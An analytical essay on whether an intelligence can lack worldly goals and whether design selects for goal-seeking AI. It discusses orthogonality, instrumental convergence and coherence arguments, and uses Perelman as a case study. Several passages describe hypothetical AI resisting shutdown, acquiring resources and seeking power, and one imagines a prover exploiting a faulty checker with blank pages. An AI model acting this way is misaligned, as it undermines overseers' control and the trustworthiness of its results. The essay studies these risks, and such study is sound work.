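# Whether an intelligence can lack goals about the material world, and whether design selects for goal-seeking systems

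## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers of artificial intelligence ask whether a mind can be excellent at solving problems yet want nothing from the physical world. The question matters outside philosophy because the best-known argument that advanced AI could endanger humanity assumes a machine that wants something. Some people think a mind without worldly goals is possible, and they point to mathematicians who lived like hermits. Others reply that evolution and engineering both keep what succeeds, and that systems that pursue goals succeed more often, so such a mind would not arise or would not last.

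Imagine a mathematician who lives alone, turns down prizes and professorships, and spends her days studying prime numbers. She is among the best problem solvers alive, and as far as her neighbours can tell, she has no plans for anything outside her room. Now imagine an AI system, the prover, that a company trained to prove theorems by reinforcement learning. A checking program scored every attempt, and the training procedure made the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The developers kept the versions that scored best and deleted the others. An admirer of the mathematician will say that the prover could be just like her, highly skilled but with no goals for the outside world. A sceptic will say that the prover was selected over many other versions, and that such selection tends to favour systems that pursue goals.

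They could both be right.

### What can exist and what is likely to be made

The admirer claims that a highly capable problem solver with no goals about the material world is possible. One real instance would prove this existence claim, and so would a sound design, even if nobody ever built it. The sceptic claims that the processes that produce capable systems favour those that pursue goals in the world. A single instance does little to support or refute this selection claim, which is about what those processes usually produce, so the evidence has to come from the processes themselves.

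A chess league shows how the two ideas fit together. A programmer can make a strong chess program search for the moves that lose fastest. The rules of chess allow this, and the program would be an expert at losing. If it entered a league whose organisers copy every winner and delete every loser, it would be gone after one round. Expert losers are therefore possible, but we shouldn't expect to find many of them in the final.

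The selection claim depends on the existence claim. If the existence claim is false, every highly capable problem solver must have goals about the material world. There is then nothing to select between, and the sceptic is right without any argument about selection. The existence claim doesn't depend on the selection claim, because selection pressure, however strong, doesn't change which programs are possible.

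The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) allows for both claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. He writes that it would not be very surprising if a space alien, as a product of evolution, had motives related to food, injury or offspring, but that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. He bases his expectation about the alien on how aliens come to exist, while his claim about the machine concerns only what is possible. Christian Tarsney (2025) makes a similar distinction among machines in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes artificial agents, roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. He writes that it is debated whether every sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but he thinks it likely that people will choose to build agents,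 since a system that carries out complex plans unaided can substitute for human labour.

A process can favour systems that do well at a task without giving any of them the task as a goal. Insects, for example, sustain complex societies by instinct without understanding what their instincts accomplish. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo calls the standard that a designer or selection process applies the "design objective", to distinguish it from any goal the system itself has. The prover's design objective is to produce valid proofs, but whether the prover itself has the goal of producing proofs, the goal of getting high scores, or no goal depends on what counts as having a goal.

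### Final goals, instrumental goals and two theses about them

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The mathematician buys coffee to stay awake and stays awake to finish a proof. If she has no further reason for wanting the proof, the proof is her final goal and getting coffee is an instrumental one. A material-world goal is a final goal whose satisfaction depends on the state of physical things outside the system. Getting coffee is not a material-world goal if she wants it only for the work.

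Bostrom's paper contains two theses, and most of the later argument uses his terms. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In his words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He concedes that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

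Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, responds to the usual objection that a really intelligent machine would notice that a goal such as making paperclips is pointless and drop it. If aliens credibly offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people could readily work out how to make a great many. They would reason well about factories and steel, and would remember to eat. That reasoning is about which actions lead to how many paperclips, so it would be the same in an agent that wanted paperclips without being paid for them. *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, makes the same argument about tiny titanium cubes. For any mind that can work out how to make cubes for pay, there could be another whose actions are directly determined by those calculations.

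The argument seems to give strong support for the claim that a mind can lack interest in human concerns without being less able. A philosopher may still call the cube-maker irrational or blind to moral facts. Bostrom can accept this, because he is talking about skill at finding means to an end, and an agent can have that skill in full while lacking whatever else rationality requires.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are *possible*. He adds in a note that the thesis does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligent system any particular goal. The Arbital entry describes it as asserting that at least one such agent exists somewhere in the space of designs, with no implication about what a researcher would want to build. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary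 goals are physically possible as well as conceivable, which is still a claim about what can exist. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, but its objection is mainly about which minds are likely to arise, and a defender of the thesis could accept much of it.

The other, less noticed limit of the orthogonality thesis is that it pairs a level of intelligence with a final goal, so a system with no final goal has no place on Bostrom's graph. The thesis supports the idea of a brilliant agent that cares only about prime numbers, but it doesn't directly support the idea of a brilliant system that cares about nothing.

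The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He allows that an agent may not find further resources worth the effort if it lacks efficient technology or has rivals as strong as itself.

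The idea has an earlier source in Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. Omohundro's "drives" are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the steps through a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

- A robot that can improve its own program will play better for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to improve itself.
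- A careless change might alter the goal, and by the robot's present standards that would spoil everything afterwards. It therefore has a reason to state its goal exactly, as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers), and to guard that function against tampering.
- A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so it has a reason to resist.
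- Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, chess included, so it has a reason to acquire them.

Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it may suggest an urge. He notes that filing a tax return serves most people's goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. Whichever word is used, the argument starts with a system that already has a final goal and acts on it. Omohundro even defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition excludes a capable system with no goals, so such a system is not a counterexample to his argument.

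How much convergence predicts, even for agents, is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits the thesis into three claims, each stronger than the last: that some things would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them to a catastrophic degree. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He finds that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim. Tarsney is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever one wants, but doubts that it always predicts much about an agent's behaviour unless the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

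### Four things that "no goals over the material world" can mean

People who say that a mind has no goals over the material world may have quite different minds in view.

The claim that an intelligence lacks goals about the material world may mean that it has *no goals at all*. Such a system answers, predicts or explains without choosing actions to achieve an aim of its own. A pocket calculator is like this, though it isn't intelligent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious example, the "Scientist AI". One part of it would generate theories to explain observations, another would use the theories to answer questions with estimated probabilities, and the whole would have no aim to act on the world. If the design works at high levels of ability, it establishes in the plainest form that an intelligence can lack goals about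 the material world. Instrumental convergence would not apply to it, because it would have no final goal from which instrumental goals could follow.

They may mean that it has *abstract goals only*, stated wholly in terms of mathematical or other non-physical objects. Admirers of the reclusive mathematician tend to have this in mind. Bostrom's example is an AI whose sole final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a mind. Although pi is not a physical thing, calculating its decimals is a physical process, and Bostrom thinks that such an agent would in many situations have reason to gather unlimited resources for it.

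A mind may instead have *goals about its own internal states only*. Omohundro's chess robot would have such a goal if its utility function referred to a count of wins stored in its memory instead of to games won. It could then skip the chess and raise the number directly. Omohundro treats this as a fault that a designer avoids by writing the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. Such a mind is not necessarily harmless. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that controls its own reward would have an incentive to preserve itself and gain resources to keep the reward coming.

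In the loosest sense, an intelligence lacks goals about the material world if its worldly goals are so limited that they call for little action. Strictly speaking, it still has such goals, but they are very small. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips might not stop once it has made them. If it maximises expected utility, it could keep checking that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and could acquire more resources for the checking, so long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected value. His conclusion assumes that the agent never stops maximising and loses nothing by running another check. Ngo takes seriously the possibility that very capable systems will have small-scale goals that give them no incentive to seek power.

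Evidence about one of these minds may not apply to another. We cannot infer from a calculator's lack of ambition what a pi-calculating agent would do with a spare data centre. The mathematician's seclusion does not show that she has no worldly goals, because she may still have small ones, such as a good dinner and a warm room. Nor can we tell from the prover's proofs alone which description fits it, or whether any does.

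### Why the answer bears on AI risk

The standard argument that AI is dangerous assumes that the AI is an agent. Thorstad treats Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument as a leading one. It has six premises. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic. There will be strong incentives to build them. It will be much harder to build such systems with the aims we intend than to build ones that merely look attractive to deploy. Some systems with the wrong aims will seek power over people. This problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

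The existence claim alone contradicts none of these premises. The argument requires that people build some dangerous agents, but it allows for any number of brilliant, harmless provers. The existence claim does offer an alternative. Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to pursue non-agentic systems, partly as research tools and partly as guardrails that check the actions of agents. This plan makes sense only if a system can be highly capable without goals of its own.

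The claim that design selects for goal-seeking systems bears on the premise about incentives, because it affects whether anyone would choose the alternative. A safe design may exist but go unused if developers and customers consistently prefer systems that pursue goals in the world. If that preference is weak, or if training can produce great skill without goals, then much of the danger depends on what people choose to build. Thorstad notes that many arguments that move from what would help an agent to what it would do also assume that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious.

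A machine that wants nothing could still do harm. Ngo allows that an AI might gain power without aiming at it. People might give it power, or its designers might build it to accumulate power even though the system itself has no such goal. His example of the second case is a system that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society.

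## What it means for a problem solver to have a goal

If intelligence meant success in reaching one's own goals, a highly intelligent system without goals would be impossible by definition, and we could refute the plainest form of the existence claim without examining any machine. Some well-known definitions of intelligence do mention goals, so it matters whose goals they are.

### Goals in the definition of intelligence

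The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than seventy earlier definitions to write their own. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote it: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter also gave it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system's policy, the rule that determines what it does after each history. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that supplies observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The system's intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of these expected rewards over all computable environments. Each extra bit of K(μ) halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

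All the goals in this formula come from the environments. Whoever sets the test decides what earns a reward, and V measures how much the system earned, whether or not it wanted any. A pupil can likewise get full marks in a Latin exam without caring about the subject. The prover would do well in an environment that rewards valid proofs, and so would an enormous lookup table that happened to contain the right ones.

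The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that, roughly speaking, an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what *it* wants, given what it has perceived. Like Omohundro's definition, this one excludes a system that wants nothing. But the prover would be just as good at proving theorems if we didn't call it intelligent, and we could restate the existence claim using another word for what it is good at.

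Other definitions of intelligence leave goals out. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins compares it with a map, which can be accurate without specifying a destination. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes the same distinction in the usual mathematical model of an agent, where the world-model and the utility function are separate parts, and notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. The comparison with a map is less convincing for a system that must gather its own data, since something has to determine where it looks. None of these definitions settles whether intelligence requires goals, except by choosing what the word "intelligence" means.

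### Instrumental and general intelligence

Müller and Cannon think that writers on AI risk switch between two meanings of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a given goal. General intelligence is the broader human kind, which in their view includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth having. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program searches for the best move and has no information about anything beyond the board.

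Müller and Cannon examine a short version of the argument for AI risk. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Loss of control requires general intelligence, because a system that can think only about chess is no threat to anyone. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, because a mind that can reflect on its goals might drop a silly one. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

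Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI suppose that such a program could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. If they are right, a mind devoted to the decimals of pi might be possible at modest ability but unstable at very high ability.

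In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that he can't find any kind of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maker could reflect on its goal. But like Omohundro's chess robot, it would judge any new goal by its present one, so it should nearly always keep the goal it has. He makes an exception for cases where a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal, because more paperclips would exist if it did.

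Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider the proposition that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means games won, the proposition is false, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to accept it, just as a more intelligent person is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

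He admits that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible, and those three claims would undermine that assumption.

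Häggström seems to have the stronger argument about a system that already has one fixed final goal, because Müller and Cannon don't explain by what standard it would reject that goal. Their main evidence is that people reconsider their goals. Häggström answers that people are confused about what they ultimately want, and that it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. But if people can solve hard problems in that condition, then great ability doesn't seem to require a fixed final goal, which supports the existence claim.

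### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives us a practical way to test whether the prover has a goal. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still assume that it is trying to win, and so predict that it will take an undefended queen. Levine thinks that a calculator's goals belong only to its user, but he finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

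It is tempting to make the test exact by saying that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some utility function. Unfortunately, every system passes. Take any policy π and define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is one that π allows, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

Any policy π is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the system follows π and 0 to all others, because following π guarantees a utility of 1 and no policy can get more. For example, a rock that lies still maximises expected utility if the histories in which it lies still are assigned 1 and all others 0.

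This is the triviality problem. Dennett's original test handles it better than the exact version does, because we can't write down the rock's utility function until we know what the rock will do, so the function doesn't help us predict anything. To be useful, a goal we ascribe to a system has to be simpler than a list of the system's behaviour, or has to be about something other than that behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues mention both remedies, which are to penalise complicated utility functions or to prevent utility functions from referring to the system's own actions.

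### Coherence arguments and the replies to them

Some argue separately that any sufficiently capable system will act like a goal-seeker, because acting otherwise would be wasteful. Suppose an agent prefers a red pen to a blue one, a blue pen to a green one, and a green pen to a red one, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. If it starts with the green pen, it will pay to swap it for the blue one, then the red one, then the green one again, ending up with the pen it began with and three pennies less.

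The mathematics behind this is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine sets out. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- It can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- Its preferences don't run in circles (transitivity).
- Small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse them (continuity).
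- Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which it prefers (independence).

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. According to the coherence argument, an agent that breaks the axioms can be led into sure losses. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, describes such a loss as using a strategy when another would never do worse and would be certain to do better in at least one situation. Since a highly capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, people have concluded that it would maximise expected utility and so would pursue goals.

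The pen example shows what is wrong with circular preferences, but the argument is weaker against an agent that breaks the axioms by having no preference between two options. Such an agent can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

Shah himself objects to the last step, from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his objection to two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The rock is one example, and Grace (2021) gives a more familiar one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home might seem to have circular preferences, but they simply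 wanted to visit Paris for a while. The axioms allow this because they constrain how preferences fit together without restricting what the preferences are about.

Grace accepts that this is logically sound but thinks it misses how coherence matters in practice. An observer can always invent a utility function that makes a creature's behaviour coherent, but the creature may still have actual preferences that conflict. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes but can be used only in the evenings. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it wants a good membership and more money for its owner, it has a reason to change, and anyone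 who can modify it has a reason to do so.

According to Grace, pressure toward coherence can come from the agent itself, from designers and selection processes that aim at success, or from competition with more coherent agents. She expects this pressure to make systems more goal-directed as well as more consistent. An agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it wastes effort, and the easiest repair is usually to settle on one consistent version of what it already roughly wants. Very few repairs would make it care only about performing one particular series of twitches.

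Shah and Grace can both be right, since he denies that coherence logically implies goal-seeking and she claims only that it makes goal-seeking more likely. Her argument doesn't challenge the existence claim, and it gives the selection claim some support, though she doesn't know how much. Humans still make incoherent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Grace says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. Pressure on such a system to develop goals would have to come from outside, for example from makers who dislike waste. Her argument therefore explains how weak goals become strong better than it explains how a system without goals would acquire its first one.

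### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues have turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their simplest example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves either towards it or away from it. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. They measure how far this behaviour supports the idea that the mouse is after the cheese as follows:

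1. Draw a causal model. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese.
2. Propose a goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of competence. For every average utility a mouse could achieve, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal. In this case the probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and one with a large β hardly ever misses.
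4. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. With β = ln 2 the formula gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches exactly.
5. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss.

The prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin toss scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

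A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. Like the chess program that loses on purpose, it fails too regularly for the failure to be an accident. The rock scores 0 because it has only one option, so assuming it has a goal can't predict its behavior better than chance does.

The team also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small, windy grid with a cliff along one side. The agent's score for the intended goal fell as they made its moves more random. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Many different policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to. Similarly, we would learn less about a prover from a hundred proofs of easy theorems than from a few proofs of very hard ones.

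The result depends heavily on which goals are tested. If the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, and the triviality problem returns. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If nobody tests for the goal a system really has, its score may be misleadingly low.

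They also prove that if a system can affect one thing only by way of another, it will look at least as directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the final one. This makes it harder to separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the prover's score depends only on whether its proofs are valid. The prover will then look at least as directed towards valid proofs as towards high scores, even if high scores are its only final goal. To tell the two apart, someone would have to change the setup so that the score no longer depended only on validity.

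Newer work disagrees about how much any such measure can achieve. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds. It also finds problems with attempts to locate goals inside a system, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more hopeful, and proposes intervening on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores the goal and keeps it stable.

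Interventions do seem to help. Levine describes a thermostat that someone has rewired to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. To keep succeeding after many such changes, a system would have to track what causes what. Levine cites a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise for a certain class of decisions. If an agent adapts almost optimally to a wide range of changes in its surroundings, an observer who knows its utility function can work out an approximate causal model of those surroundings from its choices alone. For example, if a doctor switches from one treatment to another as a hidden condition becomes more likely, the odds at which she switches reveal how effective she thinks each treatment is.

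The theorem takes the goal as given, so it doesn't show how to find one. Working out a system's goal and beliefs together is harder, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. For example, Levine's pizza drone leaves its pizza in traffic because its map mislabels the road. Someone who saw only the pizza on the road couldn't tell whether the drone had a bad map or a strange goal.

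### Criteria for ascribing a goal

Even if no measure is fully objective, some evidence makes a goal more than a convenient description.

A system shows *persistence across obstacles* if it finds another way to the same result when someone blocks the usual one. If the prover loses access to a theorem it normally relies on and constructs a different proof, this is some evidence that it has the goal of finding proofs. If the prover learned that its computer was about to lose power and took steps to prevent this, that would be evidence of a goal about the material world.

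*Sensitivity to consequences* means that the system's actions change when their effects change. The rewired thermostat fails this test. The test can also distinguish between goals that are usually achieved together. Suppose the checking program has a fault that gives blank pages full marks, and the prover learns of it. The prover should start submitting blank pages if its goal is high scores, but carry on as before if its goal is valid proofs.

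The remaining criterion is *stability across contexts*. A goal inferred in one setting should also predict the system's behaviour in others, including ones unlike those it was trained in. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this may separate true goals from spurious ones, which happen to fit the behaviour under one set of conditions.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and a system can meet all of them for one goal without having any others. A good chess program finds a new plan when its opponent blocks the old one, changes its move when the consequences change, and tries to win from almost any position. But it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. We have good reason to credit it with the goal of winning on the board, but none so far to credit it with goals about anything else.

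## What reclusive mathematicians show about ability and ambition

The mathematician who lives alone and turns down prizes has a real counterpart. In 2006 the Russian geometer Grigory Perelman refused the Fields Medal, the most coveted award in mathematics, and in 2010 he refused a million dollars. An admirer of people like him might argue as follows:

1. Some people solve problems at the highest level.
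2. Some of these people are indifferent to wealth, status and power.
3. Therefore, solving problems at the highest level doesn't require any concern with the material world.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because someone may be indifferent to all three and still care about his mother's health or whether the neighbours play loud music.

We could repair the argument in two ways. One is to weaken the conclusion to the claim that great ability doesn't require ambition for wealth, status or power. The other is to strengthen the second premise to the claim that some of these people have no goals about the material world at all. One real example is enough for either version, but a person with no material-world goals would be much more unusual than a person who only lacks those ambitions.

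### Perelman's reasons for refusing

Perelman's ability is clear from his proof of the Poincaré conjecture. You can always shrink a loop of string on the surface of a ball to a point, but a loop that runs through the hole of a doughnut gets stuck. In 1904 Henri Poincaré suggested, roughly, that any finite three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point can be stretched into a sphere. For almost a century nobody could prove it. *Manifold Destiny* (Nasar and Gruber, 2006), a magazine article for which Perelman agreed to meet the writers, reports that he posted a proof online in three parts, starting in November 2002. Four years later, at least two teams of experts had checked it and found no significant gaps.

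The first premise therefore holds for mathematics. It is less clear how far Perelman's talent extended to other fields, and the arguments about AI risk concern systems that are good at many things.

Perelman's lack of interest in rewards also looks genuine. In 1995 he turned down several American job offers and went back to a post in St Petersburg that paid less than $100 a month. John Ball, the president of the International Mathematical Union, later spent ten hours over two days trying to persuade him to accept the Fields Medal. Perelman told Nasar and Gruber that the medal was "completely irrelevant" to him. He also said that if he had made an error and someone else had used his work to construct a correct proof, he would have been pleased. This is perhaps the best evidence that he cared more about the theorem than about being the one to prove it. According to The Moscow Times' *Math Genius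 Snubs Academy of Sciences* (2011), he also didn't answer telegrams and phone calls about joining the Russian Academy of Sciences.

But the reasons he gave for withdrawing were largely about how other people behave. He was dismayed by what he saw as lax ethics in mathematics, and mentioned an old dispute with a collaborator over how to credit the author of a proof. He thought most mathematicians were more or less honest but tolerated those who weren't. He could keep quiet about this while he was obscure, but the prospect of the medal made him too conspicuous to say nothing. He didn't want to make a public fuss, so he left the profession.

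Perelman gave similar reasons for refusing the million dollars that the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, had offered for a proof of Poincaré's conjecture. CBS News' *Math Guru Perelman* quotes him telling the Russian news agency Interfax that the organised mathematical community's decisions were unjust. He considered his own contribution no greater than that of Richard Hamilton, the American mathematician whose method he had completed. Hamilton's method smooths out a complicated space with an equation that works rather like the flow of heat, and Perelman worked out how to handle the places where the smoothing broke down.

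Someone who cared only about mathematical objects would have no reason to mind who got the credit. The theorem is equally true either way.

Perelman also had firm views about who was fit to judge him. John Allen Paulos, reviewing Masha Gessen's biography of Perelman in The New York Review of Books in 2010, writes that Perelman threatened to make an unpleasant scene when the European Mathematical Society planned to give him a prize in 1996. According to the geometer Mikhail Gromov, who had worked with him, Perelman thought that his work was incomplete, that the judges weren't qualified to assess it, and that he should decide when he deserved a prize. Perelman also took offence when an American university (Princeton according to Paulos, Stanford according to Nasar and Gruber) asked for his CV. He seems to have cared how people judged his work, even though he had no use for medals and titles.

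Even his indifference to money may not have been complete. In *A Math Problem Solver Declines a $1 Million Prize*, Overbye (2010) repeats another remark to Interfax, that he took a long time to decide because he had many reasons both for and against accepting the prize. If the quotation is accurate, the money had some attraction for him.

In *My Take on Perelman*, the mathematician Tanya Khovanova, who had a similar Soviet schooling but never met Perelman, guesses at his motives. She points out that it is dangerous in Russia for people to know that you have suddenly become rich, though she admits that this wouldn't explain why he refused the medal. She adds that their generation grew up in a culture that scorned money and idolised mathematics, so a cash award might have seemed to demean the proof. Or he may have expected congratulations, and been hurt when experts spent years saying only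 that they had found no mistakes so far. These are only informed guesses, but a man who turned down a fortune because he was afraid of robbers would have an ordinary material-world goal, so the refusal alone doesn't show that Perelman had none.

There is one remark that I would leave out of the evidence altogether.

In April 2011 the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* printed an interview in which Perelman supposedly asked why he would chase a million dollars when he knew how to control the universe. The Moscow Times' *Perelman Explains Why He Refused $1M* (2011) reported it as genuine. But the next day Gessen published a list of strange errors in the interview, and several other journalists concluded that it was probably fake. Forrest, in *Shattered Genius*, an account of tracking Perelman down in St Petersburg in 2012, writes that Perelman's last interview was six years earlier, which would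 also rule out the one in *Komsomolskaya Pravda*.

When Forrest asked what he was working on, Perelman said he had left mathematics, but he wouldn't say what he was doing instead. If that was true, it counts against the idea that mathematics was all he cared about. A mind whose only final goal was to prove theorems might avoid dishonest colleagues, but it would have no reason to stop proving theorems because of them. But Perelman may have meant only that he had left the profession. Ghose notes in *Russian mathematician quietly publishes paper* that it is unclear whether he still does mathematics at home.

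Gromov thought the ideal scientist "does science and cares about nothing else". He told Nasar and Gruber that Perelman wanted to live up to this ideal, but he didn't think Perelman succeeded.

### Grothendieck, Erdős and the people who supported them

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt much of algebraic geometry, left the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, a research institute near Paris, in 1970 after he learned that some of its money came from the French defence ministry. He campaigned against militarism and the destruction of the environment, and eventually withdrew to a village in the Pyrenees. Few mathematicians would have given up such a post, so he seems to satisfy the second premise as far as status is concerned. But he left because he objected to military funding, so he clearly had a goal about the material world.

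Paul Erdős is a better example of someone devoted to mathematics. He owned very little, had no settled home for much of his life, and travelled from one colleague's house to the next, working on problems with whoever was there. His hosts fed him and handled the practical matters he neglected. But he still had to get to his collaborators, and he arranged his life around reaching them.

Perelman needed other people as well. His mother enrolled him in a mathematics club when he was about ten. Its coach, Sergei Rukshin, spent a summer teaching him English so that he could enter a specialised school. Paulos explains that Leningrad University accepted only two Jewish applicants a year, but a place on the Soviet team for the International Mathematical Olympiad guaranteed admission. Perelman's teachers helped him get onto the team. As an adult he moved back in with his mother. Forrest reports that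 they lived on her $160-a-month pension, although Perelman had once told a friend that his savings from America would last the rest of his life.

He had his comforts, too. In New York he liked to walk to Brooklyn to buy Russian brown bread. At the opera in St Petersburg he sat high up at the back because he thought the sound was best there. He told Nasar and Gruber that he was looking for friends, and that they didn't have to be mathematicians. When reporters came to his door in 2010 to ask about the million dollars, he reportedly told them that he had all he wanted. That answer fits a man who has satisfied his modest wants, though it is natural to hear it as coming from a man who wants nothing.

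These men may have been able to ignore the material world only because other people attended to it. That is a good objection to the claim that a wholly unworldly mind could look after itself, but a weaker one to the claim that such a mind can exist, which doesn't require the problem solver to be self-sufficient. An AI system is normally provided for, as Erdős was when he was a house guest, because its owners pay for the building and the electricity. Whether they would keep paying for a system with no worldly goals depends on what it does for them.

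### How typical the recluses are

We hear about mathematicians like Perelman partly because they are unusual. A medallist who accepts the medal and goes back to work makes a duller story. If we rely on the stories we remember, we will probably overestimate how many brilliant people are indifferent to rewards.

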